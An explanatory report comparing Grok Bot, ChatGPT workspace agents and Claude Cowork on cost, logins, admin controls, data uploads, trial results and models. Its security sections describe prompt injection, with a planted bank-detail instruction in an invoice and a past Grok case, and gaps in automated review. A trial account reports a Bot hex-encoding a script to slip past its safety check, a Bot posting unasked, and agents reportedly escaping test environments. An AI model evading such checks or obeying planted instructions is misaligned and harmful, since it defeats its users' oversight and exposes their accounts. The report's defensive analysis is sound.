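| Cursor Teams Standard, from August 21 | $40 | $200 | Grok Bot use beyond the weekly allowance |
| ChatGPT Business | About $25 to $30 | About $125 to $150 | Credits for workspace agents |
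| Claude Team, standard seats | About $25 to $30 | About $125 to $150 | Claude Tag's work in Slack channels |

At launch, Grok Bot with an allowance cost a small team at least four times as much as either rival. Ten days later, the difference had fallen to $50 to $75 a month. From August 26, five separate Cursor Pro subscriptions would have cost $100 a month, but without the central billing and sign-on of a team plan.

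A software company that already had Teams Premium for its programmers paid nothing more to give them Grok Bot. It would still have had to buy seats for its finance or sales staff, who had little use for the coding tool included with each seat.

The table also counts one seat per person. Grok Bot required this in August, when each Bot worked for one user, but a workspace agent or Claude Tag could serve a whole department. That lowers the cost per job if most of the five people ask for the same kind of work. A team of heavy users, however, might have needed more than Claude's standard seats. Anthropic's premium Team seats have cost about $125 to $150 each, so five would cost more than Grok Bot did at launch.

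Using Grok Bot can also increase what a customer pays for other companies' software. An early user pointed out that giving each Bot its own GitHub or Google Workspace account, so that its actions can be told apart from a person's, means paying for another seat. Letting the Bot use an employee's login avoids that charge but makes it harder to tell later who did what.

### What the same money buys

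None of the three companies charges for office work by the finished job. Their plans use a weekly allowance of unknown size, a balance of credits or a limit that resets every five hours. These have no common unit, so a buyer can't tell from the price list how many invoices an agent can process for $40. The underlying cost is easier to compare because it depends on tokens. Model providers charge separately for the tokens a model reads (input) and writes (output).

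An agent reads far more than it writes because the model rereads the earlier steps on each pass through the loop. If entering one invoice through a website takes 15 passes, and the model reads 20,000 tokens and writes 300 on each pass, the invoice uses 300,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens. The next table uses the July prices reported by Axios to calculate the cost of this hypothetical invoice. Kharisma gives the same price for Grok 4.6 as Axios does for Grok 4.5.

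| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One invoice through a website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1 | $6 | $0.33 |
| Grok 4.5 or 4.6 | $2 | $6 | $0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $1.61 |

Grok was much cheaper than Opus, as Musk had advertised, but not cheaper than Luna. Luna is only one version of GPT-5.6, so its price doesn't show that OpenAI's models were cheaper in general.

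The way an agent reaches a site can affect the cost of a job more than the model does. If the accounting site had a connector and the job took two passes of the same size, Opus would enter the invoice for about $0.22, roughly a third of what Grok would cost through the browser. An agent that misreads a page and starts again can double its cost with any model. So Grok Bot's main advantage over its rivals, using websites unattended, was also its most expensive way of working.

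Differences in token prices had little effect on subscribers who stayed within their allowance, because they paid the same monthly fee whichever model the agent used. Grok Bot had no setting for choosing a cheaper model. A cheap model lets a company offer a larger allowance for the same fee, but the allowance sizes were unpublished, so nobody outside SpaceXAI could check whether it did so.

In another forum thread, *Grok Bot Ultra users*, a person on the $200 plan described using 65% of the week's allowance on the first day and reaching 99% by the end of the third. They used about 284 million tokens on the second and third days alone. About 84% of those were cache reads, meaning text the provider had already processed and could reuse at a discount. At Grok 4.6's input price, the remaining 45 million or so would have cost about $90, excluding the charge for cached text and the higher price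 of output.

That estimate is rough because it isn't clear from the thread which models were used. If it is close, two days of use would have cost almost half the monthly fee at token prices, so the allowance was generous, but the same habits could become expensive with on-demand usage. An early tester who liked Grok Bot said he had used more tokens in one month than in the previous five years, and called this one of its biggest downsides.

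### Changes up to December 2026

SpaceXAI gave enterprise customers two weeks of free use when it opened Grok Bot to them on September 3 (SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (2026)). On October 12 the company, by then called SpaceXSI, combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X's paid features in one subscription, according to SpaceXSI's *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). The $30, $100 and $200 monthly tiers included Grok Bot, but the $8 tier did not. Team seats cost the same as individual plans, so a team of five could get Grok Bot for $150 a month, down from $200. Existing subscribers could keep their old plans.

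The new plans ended the separate allowance. By November 3, Grok Bot, Cursor and the Grok apps shared one weekly usage pool, according to Cursor's revised billing guide, so a programmer's coding could leave too little for the Bots. Subscribers paid for extra use with prepaid credit, which made a surprise bill less likely unless they turned on automatic top-ups.

SpaceXSI still didn't publish the size of the pool, but as of November 24, its *Meet Grok Bot* listed the $100 plan at 3.5 times the $30 plan's usage and the $200 plan at 12 times. Compared with the $30 plan, the $100 plan therefore gave only 5% more usage per dollar, while the $200 plan gave 80% more. One person running Bots all day on a $200 plan would get more than twice as much usage as a team sharing five $30 seats, which cost $150 in total.

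## What access and controls came with each product?

At launch, a Bot could do almost anything its user could do on any site where the user had signed it in. Employers did not yet have the access, network and audit controls that large companies expect. SpaceXAI added these on September 3, 2026, but limited most of them to the Enterprise plan, so small companies on Cursor Teams did not get those. OpenAI had offered similar controls for workspace agents since April, also mainly to large customers.

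### Lending an agent a login

The bookkeeper in the invoice example can link Gmail through a connector without giving the agent her password. Google issues a token, a long code that permits certain operations on her account, and she can cancel it at any time. According to a copy of Cursor's administrator guide from about the time of the enterprise launch, these tokens stay on Cursor's servers. The Bot requests an operation and never receives the token. A connector can therefore allow far fewer operations than the account does. For example, the Bot can't delete anything through a connector that offers only search.

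A login in the cloud browser has no such limit. Once the Bot is logged in to the accounting site as the bookkeeper, it can do anything her account allows. She wanted it to enter invoices, but if she can change a supplier's bank details, export the customer list or invite a new user, so can the Bot. Only its instructions and the approval rules limit it to entering invoices.

Cursor's guide describes this arrangement as a safeguard. A Bot acts as the signed-in employee, so it can never have more access than that person, and every action is linked to a named employee. The employer also doesn't have to manage separate machine accounts. But the accounting site will probably show the bookkeeper's name on a changed record whether she or the Bot changed it.

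Cursor advises members to use "accounts sized to the task". If the bookkeeper gave the Bot a second account that could enter bills but not pay them, the site would enforce that limit even if the model misread its instructions. This is the strongest protection available to a small company, though it may mean paying for another seat.

ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork also use the person's own logins when they work in a browser on that person's computer. But a Bot's logins are stored on a machine that all of the user's Bots can use day and night. If an employee leaves, the company can cancel their account with its identity provider, the service that handles staff sign-ins, which ends the sessions that depend on that account. The company would need to make a separate change for a supplier's portal that has its own password.

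### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a PDF. It works because the model receives the user's request and the outside material together as text, and may follow instructions in either. For example, a fraudster could send an invoice containing an instruction for any AI system to replace the supplier's bank account number, written in tiny white type that a person wouldn't notice.

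An attack of this kind once worked on Grok. A February 2025 post on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026) describes how Fabian Stelzer put instructions on X next to a made-up word. When a user gave Grok 3 that word, it searched X, found the posts and followed the instructions to write a haiku praising an AI product. Two months earlier, Willison had relayed a researcher's complaint that xAI closed all his reports of such weaknesses as "Informational". Willison thought the company wasn't taking the problem seriously.

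An agent signed in to an accounting site could do a great deal of harm. According to Cursor's guide, Grok Bot marks outside content as untrusted before the model reads it, and Auto Review uses a separate model to compare risky actions with what the user asked for. An attacker might fool both models, so Cursor also relies on measures that don't depend on a model's judgment, such as a person's approval or a list of permitted websites. Cursor acknowledges that all these defenses reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

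Auto Review also has gaps, since it doesn't check what a Bot saves to memory or most changes to settings. In principle, a planted instruction could make the Bot save a false bank account number one Friday and use it the next. An "Ask first" rule for payments would still show the user an approval card, but the user would have to notice that the number was wrong.

OpenAI said in April that workspace agents had built-in safeguards against prompt injection, but its announcement gave no success rate. Cursor's guide gives none for Grok Bot either.

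### What buyers could learn in August

The day after the launch, eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026) called enterprise controls the biggest unanswered question and listed five subjects on which it found no documentation for Grok Bot. SpaceXAI and Cursor had covered all five by October, though some of the answers weren't reassuring.

| What eWeek found undocumented | What the companies had documented by October |
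|---|---|
| Delegated logins | A Bot uses the member's own accounts, and the member types passwords and codes into the cloud browser |
| Action logs | Enterprise plan only, off until an administrator turns them on, with records kept for 90 days |
| Approval rules | Personal rules for every user, and team-wide rules on the Enterprise plan |
| Undoing actions | Approval does not reverse finished work, and customers cannot restore a computer to an earlier point |
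| Storage and deletion of routines and memory | Deleting a Bot erases them from the app; what remains on the servers follows Cursor's terms |

eWeek probably overstated how little existed in August. Tech Dev Notes recorded a whole set of Grok Bot pages on launch day, including "Approvals, security, and privacy" and "Teams and enterprises". The titles alone don't show how many of eWeek's questions those pages answered. Constellation Research had also found some basic facts, including that the cloud computer was encrypted, that customers could opt out of having their data used for training, and that isolation was per user and not per Bot.

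eWeek checked SpaceXAI's general enterprise terms from May, which normally limited data retention to 30 days after a session ended, but noted that the terms didn't establish whether this limit applied to Grok Bot. According to SpaceXAI's October documentation, Grok Bot uses Cursor's account and data settings, so a buyer needed to check Cursor's terms. Under Cursor's data agreement, the company deletes or returns a customer's data within 30 days of a written request once the service has ended. While a customer still subscribes, files and browser sessions stay on the computer's disk. An idle computer goes to sleep, but Cursor's guide warns that this doesn't delete the data.

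Being able to undo actions matters most for daily work. If the Bot files nine invoices under the wrong category, the bookkeeper has to correct them in the accounting site. She can't use Grok Bot to recall a payment or an email.

### What Grok Bot for Enterprise added

SpaceXAI opened Grok Bot to enterprises on September 3, with what xAI's announcement called "access, network, and audit controls". The same day, Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded two new security pages and a clarification that several dashboard settings were only for Enterprise customers. The next table shows this division as of October, based mostly on xAI's *Grok Bot security*.

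| Control | Cursor Teams | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Require single sign-on | Yes | Yes |
| Limit what Bots may do on employees' own computers | Yes | Yes |
| Turn Grok Bot off for the whole organization | No | Yes |
| Restrict which websites the cloud computers can reach | No | Yes |
| Stop employees from switching off Auto Review | No | Yes |
| Log of sign-ins and administrative changes | No | Yes |
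| Record of what Bots did | No | Yes, off by default |

A company on Teams therefore couldn't consult a central record of its Bots' actions or reliably keep them out of a particular service. If an employer blocks the connector to its customer database, for example, a Bot can still open the database's website in its browser. xAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* confirms this and says that blocking the website requires the network controls, which only Enterprise has. As of November, Grok Bot was on by default for Teams customers, who had no switch to turn it off, according to xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*.

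Enterprise customers also had to configure some controls themselves because the defaults were permissive. If a team had no network policy, its Bots could reach any website. At the September launch, employees could turn off Auto Review, and administrators could only ask them not to, as Cursor suggested. By October, administrators could lock it on.

Cursor recommended that security-conscious companies set a network policy and check the list of permitted connectors before anyone started using the Bot. It also suggested team-wide bans on actions that are never acceptable, with payments, external email and accepting legal terms as common examples. These bans work through Auto Review, so they depend on a model recognizing the action. Team Rules, another feature, are weaker still because they are only instructions to the Bot.

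The log of Bot actions is least informative about on-screen work, the kind that set Grok Bot apart. By November it covered tool use, commands, page visits and the reason the system allowed or refused each action. For on-screen work, it recorded the length of the session and the number of actions and screenshots, but not the screenshots, clicks or typed text. If the Bot typed $4,200 instead of $420 into the accounting site, the log would record the page visit but not the amount. An auditor would need the site's own history or the Bot's conversation to find the error.

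Some companies would have had to rule out Grok Bot at any price. Its computers ran only in Cursor's cloud in the United States, and employers couldn't choose how long data was kept. Cursor also offered no link to data loss prevention software, which looks for confidential material leaving a company.

SpaceXSI's own customer support team was more careful than the salesperson in the launch post, who no longer checked his Bot's work. SpaceXSI (2026) reported that the team first limited Grok Bot to writing internal notes and required a person to approve every change it proposed. The team loosened these limits only as results became more reliable, and it added a trace to every run so staff could see where it went wrong. A small company could start with the same limits on any plan.

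### The Grok Build uploads

Grok Build, SpaceXAI's coding agent, runs in a terminal on the programmer's own computer. A month before Grok Bot's launch, the pseudonymous researcher cereblab (2026) reported in *What xAI Grok Build CLI actually sends to xAI* that one version was sending whole repositories to the company, based on a recording of its network traffic. A repository contains a project's code and the history of every change.

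Gergely quotes cereblab's findings in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. In one test, cereblab told the agent to reply "OK" and not to read any files, but Grok Build uploaded the repository anyway. cereblab rebuilt the project from the captured upload and recovered a marked file that it had told the agent not to open. In another test, which used a 12-gigabyte repository of random files, about 5.1 gigabytes went to the company's storage, roughly 27,800 times the 192 kilobytes that went to the model.

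The uploads were more dangerous because they included the history, which often still contains passwords that a programmer deleted months ago. Grok Build also sent the unmasked contents of a file of secret keys. Switching off the "Improve the model" setting didn't stop the uploads. cereblab added that none of this showed the company had trained a model on the files.

Coding agents normally send the files they open, because the model has to read them. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sent no copy of the repository in cereblab's comparison. According to The Next Web's *Grok Build was uploading entire Git repositories to xAI’s cloud*, xAI had marketed Grok Build as not transmitting code.

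The uploads stopped on July 13, the day after cereblab published the findings. The company had changed a setting on its servers, so users didn't have to install anything, and cereblab found no uploads in six further tests. SpaceXAI said it had never kept code from customers with zero-data-retention agreements, and Musk promised to delete everything other users had uploaded. The company also pointed users to a privacy command, but cereblab tested it and found that it affected only what the company kept, not what the program sent. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) noted that nobody outside the company knew how many users were affected, whether anyone had looked at the data, or how customers could verify its deletion.

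On July 15 SpaceXAI published Grok Build's source code. Willison reviewed it with Claude Code and found remnants of the code for uploading to Google's cloud, which seemed to be disabled. One upload function now returned only an error message that the feature was unavailable. The company had released all 844,530 lines at once, without earlier versions, so he couldn't see how the feature had developed. He also hadn't seen an official explanation of why it existed. Outsiders can use the published code to check what the program sends today, but they can't use it to find out what happened to files already on the company's servers.

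The Next Web attributed Grok Build to xAI and Axios attributed it to SpaceXAI, but these are one company, which was changing its name that month. xAI's official code page calls it "SpaceXAI's coding agent harness". Grok Build was not a Cursor product, and SpaceX didn't complete its purchase of Cursor until August 14. Gergely contrasts the company's practices with those of Cursor, which indexes a project on the user's computer and sends numerical summaries to its servers without storing the code there.

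That distinction matters for Grok Bot, which runs in Cursor's cloud under Cursor's data settings. The uploads are evidence of how SpaceXAI treated consent in July, and a careful buyer would weigh them, but they don't show a flaw in Grok Bot. The risks also differ, because Grok Build uploaded files that users hadn't knowingly shared, while Grok Bot works only if users put files and logins on the provider's computer.

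### OpenAI's and Anthropic's controls

OpenAI's workspace agents came with many of the controls that SpaceXAI added more than four months later, in September, with Grok Bot for Enterprise. In ChatGPT Enterprise and the version for schools, administrators could decide which groups of employees could use, build or share agents, and which tools and actions each group could have. They could also suspend an agent and use the Compliance API to see each agent's configuration, every change to it and every run. As with Grok Bot, OpenAI promised in its announcement the most detailed controls to its largest customers, not to a five-person company on ChatGPT Business.

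The Compliance API is part of a wider logging system. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes a December 2025 update that let customers export records within minutes of an event, as files that can't be altered afterward. The update added logs of administrators' actions, sign-ins and Codex use.

ChatGPT Work left most such choices to the individual user, though administrators could control its cloud browser. OpenAI Presence, a separate product for companies that deploy agents, combined policies, simulations, lists of approved actions and human approvals, according to eWeek. It was meant for planned deployments, so it is closer to Grok Bot for Enterprise than to the August beta.

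Claude Cowork also let users set many of the limits, through connected folders and permission prompts. Claude Tag let administrators keep tools and memory separate for each private Slack channel, which Grok Bot did not.

When ChatGPT Work or Cowork used a website through the employee's laptop, any web filter or security program the employer had installed there still applied. Those protections didn't cover a Bot's cloud computer. Enterprise customers could install their own security tools on it, but Teams customers couldn't.

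Zero data retention agreements had exceptions at more than one company. Axios reported that when Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, it began keeping user data from them for 30 days to support its safety work, despite zero-retention agreements with several enterprise customers. For Grok Bot, Cursor relied on its existing agreements with model providers. Under those agreements, the providers didn't keep prompts or answers but could store material their safety checks flagged. Cursor's Privacy Mode, a separate setting, kept customer data out of training.

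Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### When several agents share a job

Permissions and approval steps apply to one action at a time. A team of agents could also fail if each agent left the checking to another. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility in people, who tend to do less when others share a duty.

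Putting several Bots in a group doesn't guarantee that the group will catch mistakes. In the invoice example, Purchasing and Invoices might each leave it to the other to check the supplier's bank details. The user could make one Bot responsible for that check and tell the chief of staff to write down what must happen before any payment. Both steps are free and work on every plan.

### Changes up to December 2026

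SpaceXAI tightened some controls during the autumn. By late November, an email that a Bot wrote during a routine stayed a draft until the user pressed Send, and forwarding a message always needed approval, according to SpaceXAI's documentation. Both rules make it harder for an attacker to use planted instructions to get a Bot to send a company's documents to an outsider. Enterprise customers could also try inference hooks, a beta feature that sends each request to a security server the customer chooses. The server can block the request before the model runs.

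Other changes widened access. SpaceXSI's documentation is inconsistent about whether Grok Bot can see payment cards saved in Vault, its store for logins and cards. The administrators' page says the Bot fills in a card without seeing its details. The users' page, updated on November 23, warns that a Bot can see the number and security code in the app's chats, so it is safer to assume that it can.

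Team Bots weaken the link between an action and a named person. If an administrator allows shared logins, which are off by default, everyone who uses a Team Bot can act through one manager's account. In chats where nobody can answer an approval card, Team Bots run without Auto Review unless an Enterprise administrator has enforced it.

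## How well did Grok Bot work, and whose models did it use?

People who tried Grok Bot at length in its first weeks found it good at research, monitoring and routine administration. It did worse with websites that block traffic from data centers, and one Bot posted to a tester's X account by mistake. Almost all the evidence comes from individuals using it for their own work, most of whom are software developers or people who write about software. In the August trials, Grok Bot ran on SpaceXAI's own models, but in October Musk said it would also use Claude.

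### Praise from inside the company

The five employee testimonials in SpaceXAI's launch post are the weakest evidence. Emma, who works in operations, said she first checked on her Bots every 15 minutes and later left them alone. Vincent, who works on growth, said he felt as if he had eight arms, like an octopus. None of the five said how many jobs the Bots did or how many errors they made.

An engineer on the Grok Bot team wrote on X, in a post that the newsletter The Code archived, that one colleague had shipped more than 2,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) in a month, and that two others had used Grok Bot to build its own foundation in four weeks. The pull requests average more than 65 a day, including weekends, which is too many for anyone to read closely. The figure shows how much code the agents produced but is weak evidence of how good it was.

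The team behind Grok Bot personally onboarded nearly 300 of its first outside users, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *How we built Grok Bot in a month*, an interview with Roman Ugarte, who helped build the product. Summify's machine-made summary of the interview adds that this took about two weeks and that one of the users owned a coffee shop. Onboarding people by hand is a good way to find faults, but it also means that the earliest reviewers had help from the product's makers when something went wrong, which later subscribers did not.

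According to the same summary, the interviewer, Lenny Rachitsky, had moved some of his tasks from other AI tools to Grok Bot. His newsletter carries a notice that he may be an investor in the companies it discusses. This is a reason to prefer the opinions of testers who paid for Grok Bot, though it doesn't make his opinion wrong.

First-day reactions are only a little more useful. In debbie.codes' *Grok Bot Just Dropped and I Had to Try It*, a developer has Bots close old GitHub issues, publish a LinkedIn post and answer email, and says she was "properly blown away". She wrote the review with a content workflow she had just set up in Grok Bot. Her review shows that the product could do these things once, but not how reliably it could do them.

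### Sixty-seven logged jobs

The most careful trial is VelvetShark's *Grok Bot after 67 real jobs*, apparently from late August. The tester had run an OpenClaw agent every day since January and moved its workload to Grok Bot for five days, logging each job whose outcome they could check. To get access, they replaced a Claude Max subscription with Cursor Ultra.

| Outcome | Jobs | Share |
|---|---|---|
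| Finished without help | 40 | 60% |
| Finished after the tester helped | 14 | 21% |
| Partly finished | 5 | 7% |
| Failed or cancelled | 8 | 12% |

VelvetShark also counted 50 jobs that needed no intervention. Only 40 jobs finished unaided, so about ten of those 50 must not have finished.

The tester set up a Bot called the COO to pass work to seven specialist Bots. For the smallest job, the tester asked in six words for a place to fix jewelry. The COO expanded this into a full brief by adding the tester's neighborhood and a preference for established, owner-run shops, and a research Bot returned four ranked shops with opening hours. The Bots had these details because the tester had copied 3,990 personal notes to the cloud computer. Someone who starts without such notes would have to explain much more.

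Three things went wrong on the first day. First, X refused the login because the request came from a data center. The tester got around this by sending the cloud computer's traffic through a Mac at home, which took about twenty minutes and some knowledge of networks. By November, Grok Bot had a setting for this. Then a Bot that was supposed to read one post on X ran the command for writing instead and published a new post from the tester's account. The new post was gone within minutes. Finally, an update to the cloud computer kept the files but removed installed programs, including the one that sent traffic through the Mac. The tester got no warning, and the programs were removed again when the computer restarted by itself.

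Auto Review, Grok Bot's automatic check on actions, evidently let the stray post through. But it stopped about ten of the 67 jobs, and the tester thought it was right every time. In one case it blocked a command that would have printed a private key on the screen. In another, it caught a script that a Bot had encoded as hexadecimal numbers to get past it. It is reassuring that Auto Review caught the script, but less so that the Bot tried to evade a safety check its user wanted.

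An Instagram post went live although the routine responsible was logged as "Interrupted before it finished", and the tester never found out which process had published it. This less obvious failure may matter more to a business. The bookkeeper in the invoice example would have the same problem if a payment went out during a routine that had supposedly stopped.

The Bot also handled outages very well during the trial. More than once, when an outside service broke in the middle of a research job, it reported that it was stuck, invented no figures, and finished after the tester repaired the connection. The tester concluded that Grok Bot should be used for research, monitoring and work with files, but that a person should supervise anything it publishes and it should not have access to money. The tester kept OpenClaw running alongside it for a few more weeks.

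Five days of use by one skilled person can't establish a general success rate. The tester chose jobs that an agent was already doing, which probably made them easier than a random sample of office tasks. The log is still more useful than launch-day posts because it includes the failures.

### Where other testers agreed

Latent Space published McAteer's write-up of five days with Grok Bot on a Cursor Pro+ account. He settled on a similar division of labor, using it daily for administration, summaries, news and project management, but not as his main agent. He doubted that it would soon write most of an engineer's code. He didn't count how often it succeeded or failed. Like VelvetShark, he was comparing it with his own OpenClaw machine. Summer thunderstorms often knock out that machine's power, and the agent stays offline until he comes home to restart it.

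He did notice that it becomes harder over time to tell which instructions still apply, because unrelated jobs pile up in each Bot's one continuous conversation. If the user tells the Invoices Bot to ignore a supplier's late fees this month, for example, nothing in the chat marks where that exception ends. This problem would not show up in a short demonstration.

Vo (2026), in *My Hands-On Review of GrokBot, Cursor Origin, and the Grok 4.6 Model*, described a week with five Bots, including one that chased unpaid invoices. Her favorite feature was being able to connect multiple accounts, and she connected four Gmail accounts and seven Slack workspaces. Lenny's Newsletter's *Grok Bot + Grok 4.6*, which summarizes the same trial, says Codex and Claude had not matched this feature. This is one of the few direct comparisons with the rivals, and it covers only that feature. Vo's main complaint was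 that she couldn't adjust much, and she still spent most of her time in Codex.

Copes's guide, last checked on August 28, draws mainly on documentation and other people's use of the product. Copes doesn't report testing it himself, but his list of common failures closely matches VelvetShark's experience. The list includes browsers that can't sign in, computers that malfunction after an update, and Bots that loop or keep talking. He recommends ordinary code for jobs that follow fixed rules. If every supplier sent invoices in the same format, for example, a short script would enter them more cheaply than an agent and in the same way every time.

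### What a fair comparison would need

Nobody appears to have published a test of Grok Bot, ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork on the same office tasks. The reviewers compared Grok Bot with OpenClaw or with their memories of other tools.

The Friday invoices would make a reasonable test. Each product would get the same accounting site with no API and the same mailbox of fifty invoices, including two duplicates, a credit note and one PDF with a planted instruction. The testers would compare the entries on the site with the invoices, because an agent's own summary can be wrong. They would also record the time, the cost, how often a person had to step in, and any action nobody had requested.

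Each task would need more than one run, because an agent can succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next. Half the runs should be done with the laptop shut, where Grok Bot ought to have its biggest advantage. Testing over several weeks could also show whether a named Bot needs less correction over time, which is the main argument for having one.

Parts of such a test already exist. AutomationBench, from the automation company Zapier, contains 657 business workflows in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and Jira, and an agent has to finish each one without breaking company rules. Artificial Analysis, an AI benchmarking firm, uses it to test models. In an announcement archived by The Code, the firm says it also tests coding agents as pairs of a model and a harness, the program that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. Office agents also need to be tested as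 pairs of a model and a harness.

### How Grok 4.6 scored

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 the day after Grok Bot, and VelvetShark identified it as the model the Bots ran on. On August 12, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis later changed the index's tests and rescored the models.

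| Model | Index on August 12 | Later index, version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 61 | 47 |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | 44 |

All four scores fell because the newer tests are harder, so only the gaps between models are worth comparing across the columns. Grok 4.6 went from two points behind Opus 5 to seven points behind, and from level with Sol to three points behind. Whether it ranked among the leading models therefore depended partly on which tests the firm had chosen in August.

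Grok did particularly well in August on tests that resemble office work. On one, GDPval-AA, it came second to Opus 5, although its lead over the next models was too small to be meaningful. On another, made up of long projects, Opus 5 got better results, but Grok finished in about 53 turns of the agent loop, compared with about 103 for Opus 5. Taking fewer turns makes an agent faster and cheaper to run.

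Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* treated the August score as a real recovery but quoted a fund manager, John Belton, who didn't think SpaceX had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. Vo had run her own blind test of writing, design and coding tasks, and ranked Grok 4.6 second, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and ahead of Opus 5. Her taste made up 70% of the score. The other 30% came from an AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which rated Grok's work very poorly and Claude's higher.

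### Why a model's score doesn't settle it

A better model might have prevented only one of VelvetShark's three first-day failures, the stray post. X rejected the login because of where the computer was, and the programs disappeared because of how SpaceXAI updates its machines. The feature Vo liked best, using several accounts on one connector, doesn't depend on the model either.

The same model can also do better or worse depending on how long the product lets it work on a problem. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, Grok 4.6 scores 44 at its high setting and 35 at its low one. That nine-point difference is three times the gap between Grok's and Sol's best scores. Published scores usually come from the highest settings, but a company that sells a fixed monthly plan has a reason to use lower ones for routine work. Grok Bot's users could not control the setting.

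Performance can also depend on how well a model fits its harness. According to Cursor, Grok 4.7, the next version, learned to understand the Grok Bot harness during training, which improved its conversation and general office work. An index that tests every model in a neutral harness can't detect this kind of advantage.

### The model router

A model router is software that chooses which AI model handles each task. It can follow fixed rules, such as sending every request for a picture to an image model, or it can use a small, cheap model to estimate how hard a request is, then send simple requests to a fast, inexpensive model and difficult ones to a stronger model. Users don't have to know which model is good at what, and the company saves money on easy work.

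Routers choose too weak a model when a task looks easier than it is. An email that says "please process the attached" seems simple, but if the attachment is a credit note that cancels part of an earlier invoice, a weak model may enter it as a new bill. Grok Bot has no model picker, so the bookkeeper can't choose a stronger model and run the job again. She can only rephrase the request and hope the router sends it to one.

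McAteer had the opposite complaint. He wanted to use a smaller model for simple jobs and save the strong one for harder work, but he could neither see nor change which model Grok Bot chose. Vo also wanted a choice of model. In *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a Cursor customer was very impressed after a week of heavy coding but couldn't tell whether the coding agents that Grok Bot started belonged to his own account or which allowance they used.

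It isn't clear how much routing there was in August. McAteer describes it as happening behind the scenes, while VelvetShark wrote that Grok Bot "gives you Grok 4.6". Both could be right if the router chose mainly between settings or versions of Grok.

### Claude inside Grok Bot

The router became much more important on October 7. Constantin reported that Musk wrote on X that day that "going forward" SpaceX would use the best model for each task, "including Claude Opus 5.5, MidJourney, Suno and other leading APIs". Midjourney makes images and Suno makes music. Musk didn't say which tasks would go to which company.

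An employee said that all Bots ran on Opus 5.5, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news report *머스크 그록 봇, 모든 봇을 경쟁사 클로드 오푸스 5.5로 구동…미드저니·Suno도 거명*. This claim goes well beyond Musk's promise to choose a model for each task. In a second post, Musk said the choice depended on whether a question was simple or complex, but he didn't name a supplier.

The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026) compared the news coverage with the companies' own pages three days later. Cursor's help article described the use of Claude as current but had no date, and Grok Bot's changelog didn't mention Claude. The site judged that five of 13 headlines stretched the evidence and one had no support. The Stochastic Parrot is machine-written, and a version of Claude judged the headlines, but these findings are easy to check.

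Claude was therefore probably running in Grok Bot by about October 10, for at least some work. Users couldn't easily confirm this, since Grok Bot doesn't show the underlying model, according to Cursor's help page. But a SpaceXAI security page says that usage analytics record which model served each request, so a company's administrator may be able to find out. Vo had complained in August that the Bots wrote with "Claude Slop", her term for a bland style, but writing style is poor evidence of which model produced a text.

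The change makes the August trials weaker evidence about the later product. VelvetShark tested Grok 4.6 and found it weak at complex coding, and a Bot running on Opus 5.5 might well do better. It might also lose whatever SpaceXAI had gained by training its own model for the Grok Bot harness. 송 noted that the company hadn't published terms for how outside models would handle customers' data, though Cursor's existing agreements with model providers may cover this.

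Musk conceded in his statement that Grok isn't always the best model for office work. In August he had predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models", but two months later he was offering subscribers a rival's model under the Grok name. When SpaceX bought Cursor, people worried that it would push Cursor's customers toward Grok. With Grok Bot, SpaceX instead steered Grok subscribers toward a rival's model.

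SpaceXSI could still compete with Anthropic for customers. A bookkeeper who chooses Grok Bot over Cowork pays SpaceXSI, stores her logins on its computers and teaches its Bots her routines, even if the Bots run on Claude. But Anthropic, which already buys computing power from SpaceX, presumably earns something each time a Bot uses its model, and it controls the price and terms.

### How many people used it

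The firmest figure for Grok Bot's users is the nearly 300 people whom Ugarte's team onboarded by hand in the summer of 2026. It doesn't show how many people joined later or stayed. For comparison, Constantin cited a report in October that Muse, Meta's personal agent, had passed 3 million weekly users. Grok Bot's revenue would be hard to separate even with full financial accounts, because it is bundled with other products.

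Grok Bot may have taken some customers from Anthropic. VelvetShark gave up Anthropic's Claude Max for it, though they were already doing most of their work in OpenAI's Codex. The Cursor customer who asked about coding agents had long used Claude Code and intended to stay with Grok Bot and Cursor. Two people are very little evidence about the wider market.

Others held back because they distrusted xAI. Tsai (2026), a Mac developer, collected opinions on his blog in September. One came from Dare Obasanjo, who had heard good things about Grok Bot from people he takes seriously but refused to use it on principle. Tsai didn't trust xAI with his data, though he guessed that most people would eventually "throw caution to the wind". Constantin mentions a user who kept using Grok Bot in October but hadn't connected it to his email, which would rule out the first step of the invoice job.
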